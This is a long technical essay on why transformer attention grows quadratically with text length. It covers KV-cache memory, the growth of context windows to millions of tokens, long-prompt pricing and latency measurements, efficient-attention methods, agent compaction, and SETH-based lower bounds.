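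Reading the cache also slowed generation. To write one token, GPT-3 fetches 4.7 MB of cache for each earlier token and does 4.7 million operations with it, or one per byte. An A100 can do about 150 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte. Larger batches don't help, since every request has its own cache. *KVQuant* (2024) concludes that memory speed always limits this step, and Pope and colleagues describe the chip's computing core as "essentially idle" while the cache loads. The same holds for newer models. According to *SPHERICAL KV* (2026), processing long texts faster depends mainly on storing and moving fewer bytes, rather than on doing fewer calculations.

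When a model reads a text rather than writing one, it processes all the tokens in parallel, so it can use each key it fetches for many queries. Arithmetic is then the main limit, and the quadratic cost starts to matter, but only for long texts. In a model with GPT-3's dimensions, attention over a whole text takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined when the text is about 148,000 tokens long.

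One kind of memory use did grow with the square of the text's length, because early software stored the complete table of scores between all pairs of tokens. Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020), in *Reformer*, calculated that this table takes 16 GB for a single text of 64,000 tokens, which they called "impractical" and a hindrance to using transformers on long texts. In the experiments in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), this memory use limited ordinary attention to 4,096 tokens on a graphics card with 11 GB.

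But software doesn't have to store the whole table. Kitaev and colleagues pointed out in the same paragraph that it can work through the queries one at a time, though possibly more slowly. In December 2021, *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* presented a method that gives exactly the same results as ordinary attention with very little working memory, but the number of operations still grew with the square of the input length.

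The main bottleneck changed over time. Around 2020 it was often the table of scores, especially in training. While context windows were a few thousand tokens long, it was the cache. The quadratic arithmetic became a major burden only when windows passed about 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (128,000 tokens) and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 (200,000) did so in November 2023. The exact threshold for those models is unknown because neither company has published their dimensions.

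By then the cache had also become smaller. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports 0.33 MB per token for Meta's Llama-3-70B, a fourteenth of GPT-3's figure. A million tokens still take 328 GB, which exceeds the combined memory of four H100 chips.

### Who argued from the square law?

An early version of the argument appears in *From GPT to AGI*, a forum thread from the time of GPT-3. Someone had suggested that agents built on such models could wage cyberwar, and a commenter replied that the obstacle was the memory attention needs at runtime, not the number of parameters. The commenter said that even the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, could take 300 GB with a window of 30,000 tokens, and that beyond that Google's largest chip clusters would not have enough memory. The commenter concluded that longer windows would need more efficient attention or a different architecture.

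The 300 GB figure is roughly the memory needed to store the score tables of all 144 heads in that model. The cache for the same text takes only 1.1 GB. The commenter was right about the software of the day, but the supposed limit near 30,000 tokens disappeared, without any change to attention itself, once programs stopped storing the tables.

In the spring of 2023, the newsletter post *AI 9 the merge and the million tokens* named as one of its week's two big developments a paper that claimed to extend the context window to a million tokens, with computation growing only in proportion to length. The post called this hugely important if it had no serious drawbacks, but passed on a warning that the result was about as preliminary as a drug trial in mice. For a model of GPT-3's shape, removing the quadratic part of attention would have saved under 3% of the arithmetic at 2,048 tokens and 93%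 at a million, so it would have mattered a great deal for long texts but hardly at all for the way most people used language models at the time.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the case at greater length in *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*, published in Understanding AI in December 2024. He estimated that GPT-3 needs about 415,000 attention operations to process a prompt of 10 tokens and 460 billion for one of 10,000. But each operation takes only about 512 FLOP, so the 460 billion operations make up some 6% of the computation needed to read the longer prompt.

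Lee's argument was stronger for much longer texts. Google charged twice as much per token for Gemini 1.5 Pro once the context passed 128,000 tokens, and he thought attention was probably the reason. That is plausible, since a model with GPT-3's design would need about twice as much computation per token to read a text of 148,000 tokens as to read a very short one. He predicted only that scaling up transformers "isn't going to be a solution on its own" for models that can handle billions of tokens.

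A year later, Lee (2025) went further in *Context rot*. He suspected that the trend towards longer tasks would "relatively soon" meet fundamental limitations of attention. He was thinking of software projects that take people days, weeks or months. He also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who saw no reason the company couldn't build a context window of 100 million words straight away. Lee agreed, but thought using it might be "stupendously expensive".

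Part of Lee's evidence concerned accuracy rather than the amount of computation. Researchers at Adobe hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that could be linked to it only with some background knowledge. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 70%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 88% to 30%. Both models had enough computation to process the text but failed to use it well. More efficient attention would not necessarily fix this, and Lee noted that nobody fully understands why it happens.

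None of these writers concluded that quadratic attention made language models safe. Lee worried that it would hold back useful work. Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* likewise links weak long-term memory to a delay in human-level AI, and says that existing add-ons such as searchable databases won't be enough.

An essay in Rationale Magazine (2023) came closer to a conclusion about safety. It argued that models like GPT-4 are limited by design because they learn associations between words, don't "truly 'understand' language" as people do, and make things up as a result. It also predicted that rising training costs and a shortage of data would slow progress within a few years. On these grounds, the essay considered it very unlikely that language models would surpass people at a wide range of tasks within ten years, and expressed less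 concern than many others about aligning them with human intentions. It is a mistake to cite this argument as a forecast based on the quadratic cost of attention, because it doesn't depend on that cost or on the length of the text.

In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, Newport argued that language models can't plan because information passes through them in one direction, without loops. He asked whether this meant people were safe for now from a real HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He answered "Not necessarily", because developers could combine a language model with a separate program that does plan. Short context windows don't necessarily make people safe either, since a model can search a large archive and load only the relevant pages. Lee also described this technique, and warned that it fails when the search returns the wrong documents.

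### From a growth law to a limit

The rate at which a cost grows doesn't show when it becomes too high unless someone also specifies a budget. The table below estimates the cost for a model of GPT-3's shape with full attention in every layer, counting only the computation needed to read the text once. The estimates round the 2021 rental price from the first section up to a dollar an hour for 100 trillion operations a second, and assume that the hardware reaches 30% of that speed.

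| Length of text | Compute | Cost of compute | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | Under 1 cent | 10 GB |
| 40,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 16 cents | 190 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | $25 | 4.7 TB |
| 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | $220,000 | 470 TB |
| 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $22 million | 4,700 TB |

At 2021 prices and with no improvement in methods, a law firm could easily have paid for the arithmetic of reading a million tokens, though finding 59 chips to hold the cache would have been harder. Few customers would have paid for the same model to read a billion tokens, so Lee's claim about billions holds up well. Even at that length the barrier is economic, since the reading would take only about a two-hundredth of the compute that trained Grok 4.

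If attention dominates the compute, a text a thousand times longer needs a million times as much. In the margin formula from the first section, squaring the margin doubles its logarithm and therefore the forecast wait. The hobbyist in that section, whose budget stays flat, would wait 9.2 years instead of 4.6, provided that methods for attention improve as fast as methods in general. In any case, developers have found ways to use quadratic attention in less of the model. Kimi Linear, for example, keeps it in only a quarter of its layers, according to *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*.

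An argument for safety must also assume that the dangerous uses of a model require long texts. Some do, such as searching a large body of code for a weakness without knowing where to look, but others fit easily into even the shortest context windows. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers asked people to tell real news articles from ones written by GPT-3 models of different sizes, and found that this was harder with larger models. The articles were about 200 words long, or some 270 tokens, which is less than a seventh of GPT-3's context window at the time.

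## How did context windows grow to a million tokens?

GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens could easily hold a forged news article, but it was too small for a large program or the files of a lawsuit. Developers enlarged context windows nearly 500-fold in less than four years. Several of their methods reduced only the memory that attention needs. Its computation continued to grow quadratically with the length of the input, and some leading models of 2026 still show that growth in their response times.

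### Four years of growth, then a plateau

| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | about 32,000 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| Early 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 |
| November 2024 | Qwen2.5-Turbo | 1,000,000 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 1,000,000 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,050,000 |
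| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | 4,000,000 |

Most of the growth came between 2022 and early 2024, when windows went from 4,096 tokens to a million, according to Lee. In *Qwen*, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Turbo also had a million-token window. By early 2026, windows of this length were ordinary. AI Central's *The million token models* listed five leading models that had them and concluded that window size no longer set these models apart.

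The largest companies have stayed near a million since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for the answer. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives the same limits for GPT-6 Astra's successor. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 1.05 million for Google's model. Meta had advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout, but AI Central reports that in independent tests the model's recall got worse beyond one million.

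### The price of a long prompt

Companies at first charged extra for long requests. Above 200,000 tokens, Anthropic raised the price to about twice the normal rate for input and 1.5 times for output, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Drops Long-Context Pricing*. It abolished this surcharge on 13 March 2026. A request of 900,000 tokens now costs the same per token as one of 9,000, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. The change surprised Willison (2026, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*) because Google still charged more above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI above 272,000 for GPT-5.4.

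OpenAI has kept its surcharge, which applies to the whole request. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a prompt of 272,000 tokens therefore costs $2.18 and one of 273,000 costs $4.37. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has no surcharge and, as Willison (2026) points out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the same base price. The table gives the cost of reading 900,000 new tokens, excluding any charge for the answer.

| Model | Normal input price per million tokens | Price at 900,000 tokens | Cost of the prompt |
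|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, before 13 March 2026 | $5 | $10 | $9.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from 13 March 2026 | $5 | $5 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $5 | $4.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $16 | $14.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $8 | $7.20 |

At 2021 prices, the arithmetic alone for processing a million tokens of input with a model of GPT-3's dimensions would have cost about $25. A far more capable model now processes the same amount for $8, which presumably includes a profit.

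### Exact attention with less memory traffic

Part of the improvement came from software that calculates exactly the same result in a better order. A GPU has a small amount of fast memory and a much larger amount of slower memory. Writing the full table of attention scores to the slower memory and reading it back took time as well as space. FlashAttention (2022) divides the work into blocks small enough for the fast memory and never stores the full table.

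The difficulty is that the attention weights have to add up to 1, which seems to require all the scores at once. FlashAttention gets around this by keeping three running values for each query: the highest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials of the scores (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the value vectors (o). When the next block brings scores s₁, s₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …, the program updates them:

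m′ = max(m, s₁, s₂, …)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ e^(sᵢ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) · o + Σ e^(sᵢ − m′) · vᵢ

The factor e^(m − m′) rescales the earlier totals whenever a higher score appears. After the last block, o divided by ℓ equals the output of ordinary attention.

Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, call this the most important work on efficient attention in years. They also stress that, although it made long texts practical on existing chips, the number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length.

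### Smaller caches

Shrinking the key-value cache required a change to the model itself. In GPT-3, each of the 96 heads in a layer has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. Each head still has its own queries, so heads that share keys can attend to different tokens.

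If GPT-3 had 8 sets of keys and values per layer instead of 96, each token would take up 0.39 MB of memory (2 × 96 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes), a twelfth of the original 4.7 MB.

| Sets of keys and values per layer | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens | 80 GB chips to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (GPT-3) | 4.7 MB | 4.7 TB | 59 |
| 8 (grouped-query) | 0.39 MB | 393 GB | 5 |
| 1 (multi-query) | 0.05 MB | 49 GB | 1 |

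The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced latent attention, which instead compresses the keys and values into a short stored vector for each token and derives them from it when needed. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, this relieves the memory bottleneck when the model writes but doesn't reduce the quadratic work of reading a long prompt. The same is true of shared keys, because the model still has to compare every query with every earlier key.

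A cache that grows linearly with context length also becomes too large eventually. In August 2024 the start-up Magic announced a model with a window of 100 million tokens. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Magic calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100 chips per user just to store a cache of that length. Llama 3.1 already uses grouped-query attention; GPT-3's original design would need about 5,900 chips. Magic wrote that its own model needed a small fraction of one chip, and that its method used roughly one-thousandth of the compute per token that Llama's attention would at that length.

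### Fewer comparisons

Other methods reduce the number of comparisons. The simplest is sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of tokens just before it. With a window of 1,000 tokens, a million-token text takes about a billion comparisons per head instead of 500 billion. Information can still travel further, but only by passing through several layers. If a contract defines a term on its second page and uses it on its fiftieth, no single layer can connect the two.

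Learned sparse attention selects which tokens to attend to by their content instead of their position. In DeepSeek's V3.2, each token attends to only 2,048 earlier ones, and a smaller component, the Lightning Indexer, chooses them. But the indexer has to score every earlier token, so its compute still grows quadratically with context length. Ramirez and colleagues calculated the compute per layer for both parts. At about 52,000 tokens, the indexer and the attention each take 28 trillion FLOP. At a million tokens, the indexer takes 16 times as much as the attention and accounts for 94% of their combined compute.

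These figures come from a company that sells an alternative, but *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) also describes such methods as constant-factor speedups. Those speedups can still be large. Alibaba reported that sparse attention cut Qwen2.5-Turbo's time to start answering a million-token prompt from 4.9 minutes to 68 seconds. DeepSeek's V4 further shrinks the quadratic part of the computation by running its indexer over a compressed version of the text.

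Millidge's method replaces the full search with a tree. The model summarises groups of keys, then summarises groups of those summaries, and so on. A new query starts at the top and follows only the most promising branches. If each summary covers ten items and the query keeps the best 100 at every level, a query in a million-token text would make at most about 6,000 comparisons over six levels, instead of a million. The total work grows faster than the length of the text but more slowly than its square. Millidge reports that existing models can be converted with a billion tokens of extra training and keep their performance on reasoning and programming tests. The method's advantage over its rivals becomes large only beyond a million tokens.

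Linear attention gives up individual comparisons altogether. If the model uses the raw match between a query q and each key k as the weight, the output is

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = q(k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + …)

where each k₁ᵀv₁ is a table of numbers. The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the model can keep it as a single table and add to it with every token. In practice it first transforms the queries and keys to keep the weights positive. State-space models such as Mamba use a closely related running summary. For heads of GPT-3's size, the tables would take up 302 MB in total, the same as an ordinary cache of 64 tokens, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a billion.

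A fixed-size summary can't preserve everything in an arbitrarily long text. Ramirez and colleagues note that models that rely on one summarise and classify well but are poor at reproducing an exact passage from much earlier. Most developers therefore build hybrids. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, which divides the quadratic term by four.

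For a million-token text on a model of GPT-3's shape, that change would reduce the work for the last token by about 70%. As texts get longer, the saving rises towards a factor of four but never exceeds it. This contradicts the claim by Ramirez and colleagues that the advantage of hybrids shrinks towards nothing.

Quality has been a more serious obstacle. The Chinese company MiniMax built its M1 model as a hybrid, which needed less computation, but in 2025 it returned to full attention in every layer for M2, even though full attention's computation grows quadratically with context length. During development, its hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests but did worse at larger scale on questions that require several linked steps. The software for hybrids was also less mature.

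### Longer positions and reused prompts

A model with enough memory for a million tokens can still fail if its training did not include positions that far into a text. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that increase along the text. Beyond the training length, some of these angles fall outside the range used in training. A method called YaRN slows the slower rotations so that a longer text stays within that range, and leaves the fast ones, which distinguish neighbouring words, nearly unchanged. Developers can then extend an existing model instead of training a new one on long texts from the start. Ramirez and colleagues extended a model's window from 262,000 tokens to 512,000, one million and two million, with further training at each stage.

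Prompt caching saves work when several requests begin with the same text. The provider keeps the key-value cache from the first request and processes only what is new in the next. This matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and resends its growing history at each one. An agent that makes 100 calls with the same 100,000 tokens of history sends ten million tokens. With GPT-6.2 Astra that would cost $80 at the normal price and about $5 with caching, including the charge for storing the history. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists a similar discount for Gemini 4 Argon, at $0.20 per million cached tokens against $4 for new ones. Even with caching, the model still has to compute attention over the history by comparing every new token with the stored keys.

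The discount makes long histories affordable but not free. Epoch AI calculated that a Claude Opus 5 request with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new ones and a 1,000-token answer costs about 8 cents. With 900,000 cached tokens, the history alone would cost 45 cents per step.

### Timing the first token

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how their models process long prompts. Their different prices for long requests led Epoch AI to measure the delay before the first word of the answer. The model reads the prompt during this delay, and reading takes up most of it when the prompt is long. Comparing the delay at different prompt lengths should therefore show whether the work grows in proportion to the length or faster.

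The tests covered two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two of Anthropic's, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, with prompts from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Each prompt consisted mainly of text from old books and ended with an instruction to reply only "OK". A new 16-digit number near the beginning prevented the provider from reusing work on the rest of the prompt. Epoch AI switched off reasoning, sent the requests one at a time and shuffled the lengths, so that a busy hour would not affect only the long prompts. It then fitted the curve

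T = α + βx + γx²

where T is the delay in seconds, x is the length in millions of tokens and γ measures the quadratic part. The delays in this table follow from the fitted curves:

| Model | Requests | γ (95% interval) | Delay at 100,000 tokens | Delay at 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 8.0 (6.8 to 9.1) | 1.3 s | 11.2 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 10.4 (9.0 to 13.0) | 1.9 s | 18.0 s |
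| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | −0.2 (−1.2 to 1.3) | 1.8 s | 11.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.6 (−6.3 to 9.7) | 3.8 s | 20.2 s |

The curves for both OpenAI models have a clear quadratic part. For Terra, another 10,000 tokens add 0.07 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds to one of a million. For Sonnet 5, they add about 0.13 seconds at either length. Two other statistical methods, which treat queues and network delays differently, gave similar curves. Epoch AI calls the result for Opus 5 inconclusive. The best fit is nearly straight, but the measurements were so noisy that the interval includes a quadratic part as large as Terra's.

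Near the end of their context windows, Terra and Sonnet 5 have almost the same delay. About half of Terra's delay at 850,000 tokens comes from the part that grows with the square of the input length, but Terra starts with less delay per token than Sonnet 5. OpenAI could therefore sell a million-token window without eliminating quadratic growth, while Anthropic apparently sold one after largely eliminating it, at least in Sonnet 5.

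OpenAI may also have reduced the quadratic part. The quadratic and linear parts of the delay are equal at about 690,000 tokens for Terra and 1.1 million for Sol, compared with 148,000 for the arithmetic of a model with GPT-3's dimensions. This is only a hint, because delays are an imperfect measure of arithmetic. Epoch AI's later measurements are consistent with it. GPT-6 Astra still has a significant quadratic part, with a γ of 11.6. GPT-6.1 Sol's γ is 4.8, 59% lower than GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-6.1 Sol takes a second longer than GPT-6 Sol to respond at 50,000 tokens but is two seconds faster at 850,000.

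The difference would matter much more in longer windows. If the curves continued to ten million tokens, Terra would take about 14 minutes to begin its answer and Sonnet 5 just over two minutes. Epoch AI treats this extrapolation as a stress test, since none of these models accepts a prompt that long and their developers could change how they process long prompts.

### A window of twelve million?

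The start-up Subquadratic has made the boldest recent claim, a 12-million-token window for its model SubQ. It launched with the model and $29 million in funding in May 2026, according to Dotson (2026) in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, which also reports the window size. But the model offered at launch was a preview with a one-million-token window, and Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* describes the 12 million as a research result.

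The evidence for that result is thin. In June, Ramirez and colleagues, who work for the company, hid one unique code in each of 50 texts of about 12 million tokens. The model found 49 of the 50 codes while attending to only 0.13% of the token pairs. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as about 90%, and finding a code is the easiest kind of long-text task. The technical report leaves out how the model chooses which tokens to attend to, so other researchers can't check the claim that this choice takes only linear time. It does mention numerical problems above about eight million tokens.

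Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the company's first generally available model a smaller window of four million tokens. Its chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to that length before expanding it. By the company's measurements, Savant begins to answer after 10.3 seconds at one million tokens and 45 seconds at four million. That is close to linear growth, but at one million tokens it is only about three seconds faster than Epoch AI's estimate for Sonnet 5. Subquadratic's *Efficiency is Intelligence* lists an input price of $0.10 per million tokens, so filling the window costs 40 cents. If customers' tests confirm these figures, the argument from quadratic growth in computation will be much weaker at four million tokens. The company's figures for twelve million tokens will remain laboratory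 results until someone outside the company repeats them.

### How much of the window works?

A model can accept a long text and still use it badly. In 2023 Greg Kamradt tested this by inserting an unrelated sentence about San Francisco into a long document and asking models about that sentence. Lee recounts that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 did worse as the document grew, especially when the sentence was near the middle. By March 2024, Claude 3 was much better at this test.

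On harder questions, models again lost accuracy as prompts grew longer, a problem users call context rot. In Adobe's 2025 study, for example, a model might have to name the character who had visited Dresden, when the only clue in the text was that Yuki's home stood beside the city's Semper Opera House. Llama 4 Scout, advertised as having a ten-million-token window, answered 82% of such questions correctly in short prompts but 22% at 32,000 tokens. Results were even worse when the question asked about Saxony instead, which also required knowing that Dresden is in Saxony.

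Its causes are uncertain, but the arithmetic of attention suggests one. The weights add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens compete with the relevant one. Suppose one token in the text has a score of 10 and all the others have 0. Its weight is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

which comes to 91% in a text of 2,048 tokens and 2% in a text of a million. To keep the same weight, its score would have to rise to 16.2. Training can produce such sharp differences, and a real model has many heads and layers, so this dilution is not inevitable. It does mean that a model has to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more cleanly as the text grows.

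In early 2026, models with equally long context windows differed greatly in how well they used them. The MRCR v2 test puts several similar requests into a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, while AI Central gives 26.3% for Gemini on the same test. AI Central also cites HELMET, a Princeton benchmark on which most models' summaries got worse beyond 32,000 tokens.

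Results from late 2026 are better, though most come from developers. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning across several long documents, Subquadratic reports 84.5% for Savant, 84.2% for OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna and 82.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model with an ordinary-sized window did almost as well as one with a four-million-token window. Subquadratic also reports 92.6% on four-million-token texts in RULER, a set of 13 tasks that include tracing linked facts and counting frequent words. It gives no results for rival models at that length.

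A model can score well at finding facts and still do poorly at useful work. The June version of SubQ scored 99% on RULER at 128,000 tokens but completed only 13% of simulated finance tasks in business software. Leading models did little better: Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16% and GPT-5.5 completed 18%. Ramirez and colleagues also found that the versions of their model with the highest MRCR scores were often not the best at analysing contracts or code.

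Whedon told Dotson that the companies he works with typically limit prompts to 100,000 or 200,000 tokens, even when the model accepts a million. He sells longer windows, so he has reason to call this a missed opportunity, but the companies may have noticed that their results get worse beyond that length. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes a similar problem in Vending Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Some models began making ruinous decisions well before their windows were full.

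### Working past the window

Many agents replace their history with a summary when it gets too long, so they don't have to keep all of it in the context window. This step is called compaction. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, does this by default before it reaches 272,000 tokens, although the GPT-5.6 models accept about four times as many. Senior OpenAI employees have publicly advised against raising the limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends compaction as the main strategy for long-running agents and describes how to delete old search results and other tool output.

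With compaction, the attention computation for a long project grows linearly with the project's length instead of quadratically. Reading N tokens in one piece takes about N²/2 comparisons per head. An agent that works in windows of w tokens goes through N/w windows at w²/2 comparisons each, for a total of N·w/2. For a project of ten million tokens and windows of 250,000, this is a fortieth of the comparisons. The summaries add some text to each window, but the growth is still linear.

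An agent loses detail when its context is compacted. In Anthropic's announcement of its million-token window, one customer described an agent that searched through databases and source code until compaction removed what it had found, and then repeated its work without making progress. Another customer raised the window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall, presumably because it had to repeat fewer searches. Anthropic chose these testimonials to promote the larger window. The announcement also claimed that users no longer needed to summarise or clear old text, which is hard to reconcile with the company's advice on compaction.

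Agents can also search material outside the window and keep notes. An agent working on a large program might look up every file that mentions a function, read three of them and write its conclusions in a notes file. Recursive language models go further by splitting a long input into parts, calling themselves on each part and combining the answers. Ramirez and colleagues rate this as one of the most capable ways around a short window, but note that it can be slow and expensive and that no single call includes the whole text.

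The best mix of context and outside notes depends on how the model's costs grow with context length. Epoch AI suggests that if costs stay linear, it may become economical to keep most of an agent's history in the window, while quadratic costs favour outside notes and frequent compaction. Either way, the window doesn't set a firm limit on the length of a project. Someone who relies on the window to keep a model from finding weaknesses in a large program can't just show that the program is too long to fit. They also have to show that the weaknesses depend on details in distant files that the agent never loads together and that its notes leave out.

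## Was the quadratic cost proved to be unavoidable?

OpenAI's models still take disproportionately longer to process long prompts, and from 2022 onwards theorists offered a possible reason. They proved that no method can compute attention much faster than by comparing all pairs of tokens, provided that a conjecture about an apparently unrelated problem is true. Such a proof would be a firmer basis for a safety margin than any trend in prices, because no engineer could get around it. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the conjecture. The bounds on attention largely still hold, because they also follow from a weaker conjecture that nobody has refuted. But they never applied to most of the methods that made long context windows affordable.

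### How to prove that one problem is as hard as another

Computer scientists can seldom prove outright that a problem takes a long time to solve. NP, for example, is the large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that nobody has proved that any NP problem needs a circuit whose size grows faster than linearly with the input.

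Researchers therefore settle for conditional lower bounds. Such a proof shows how to turn any fast method for one problem into an unexpectedly fast method for another, so anyone who doubts that the second method exists should also doubt the first. Fischer (2026) adds in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* that the assumptions behind these proofs mark the limits of what people know how to compute and show where to look for something better, and are not dogmas.

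For attention, the other problem is satisfiability. A formula has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. Each clause has at most three entries in 3-SAT and at most k in k-SAT. A formula with v variables has 2ᵛ possible assignments, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as v grows.

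*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, sets out two conjectures about how fast satisfiability problems can be solved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, is that for some fixed c above zero, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cv) steps. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that the possible saving over 2^v steps vanishes as clauses get longer: for every ε above zero, there is a clause length k at which no method solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)v) steps.

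The orthogonal vectors problem links satisfiability to attention. It starts with two lists, each containing n vectors of zeros and ones. Each vector might mark the days on which one person is busy, with nurses in one list and doctors in the other. The question is whether some nurse and some doctor are never busy on the same day. Checking every pair takes about n² comparisons. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no method can answer the question in n^(2−ε) steps, even when the vectors' length is only a constant multiple of log n.

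Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, gives a small example of how a formula becomes a pair of lists:

(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

One list has a vector for every way of setting the x variables, and the other has a vector for every way of setting the y variables. Each vector has one number per clause, which is 0 if that half of the assignment makes the clause true and 1 if it doesn't. Setting x₁ to false and x₂ to true gives (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ to true and y₂ to false gives (0, 1, 1). These two vectors have no 1 in the same position, so the two halves together satisfy every clause.

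With 100 variables, each list has 2⁵⁰ vectors, and checking all pairs takes as long as trying all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. A method that solved orthogonal vectors in n^1.9 steps would take only 2⁹⁵ steps. The exponent would shrink by the same proportion for formulas of every size and clause length, which would contradict SETH.

### From vectors to attention

A single run of attention can solve the orthogonal vectors problem. The last two steps below come from *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026).

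1. Flip every bit in the second list. A vector a from the first list has an orthogonal partner exactly when its best match with a flipped vector, counted in shared ones, equals the number of ones in a.
2. Use the first list as queries and the flipped list as both keys and values. Multiply the queries by a large factor β, so that almost all the weight falls on the best matches.
3. Multiply each output with its original query, number by number, and add up the products. The result is a weighted average of the match scores, and it falls short of the highest score by at most (ln n)/β.

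For a million vectors, ln n is 13.8, so with β = 55 the average is within 0.25 of the highest score. The scores are whole numbers, so rounding the average gives the highest score exactly. Anyone who could compute attention in n^1.9 steps could therefore also solve orthogonal vectors in about n^1.9 steps.

*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles et al., 2022) proved quadratic lower bounds for several forms of attention, assuming SETH. The bounds also cover approximate methods that keep the error in each output number small. They apply to worst-case inputs and don't rule out a faster randomized method that is nearly always correct.

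Alman and Song (2023) showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* that the time needed to compute attention depends on the size of the numbers in the queries, keys and values. They considered vectors whose number of entries is proportional to log n. If the largest entry, B, grows more slowly than √log n, attention can be computed in almost linear time. If B is of the order of √log n, SETH implies that every method takes essentially quadratic time on some inputs. Both results allow an error that shrinks as a power of n, such as 1/n.

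The fast method replaces the exponential function in attention with a polynomial, so a program can add up the keys' part of each term once, as in linear attention. *Poly-attention* (2026) applies the same technique to a more general kind of attention.

This works only while the scores are small. The polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 is within 0.01 of eˣ for a score of 1, but for a score of 10 it gives 644 instead of 22,026. Higher powers would correct this, but they take a lot of computation. For vectors of 128 numbers, the length in GPT-3's heads, a polynomial of degree 2 has 8,385 separate terms and one of degree 4 has 12 million. Comparing a query with all the keys in a million-token text takes less computation than using the degree 4 polynomial.

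A model also needs large scores to find one fact in a long text. In the dilution example from the previous section, a single token had to reach a score of 16.2 to keep 91% of the weight among a million tokens. Alman and Song's condition on B doesn't determine whether a particular model falls in the easy or the hard case, because it describes how B grows with n but doesn't specify the constants.

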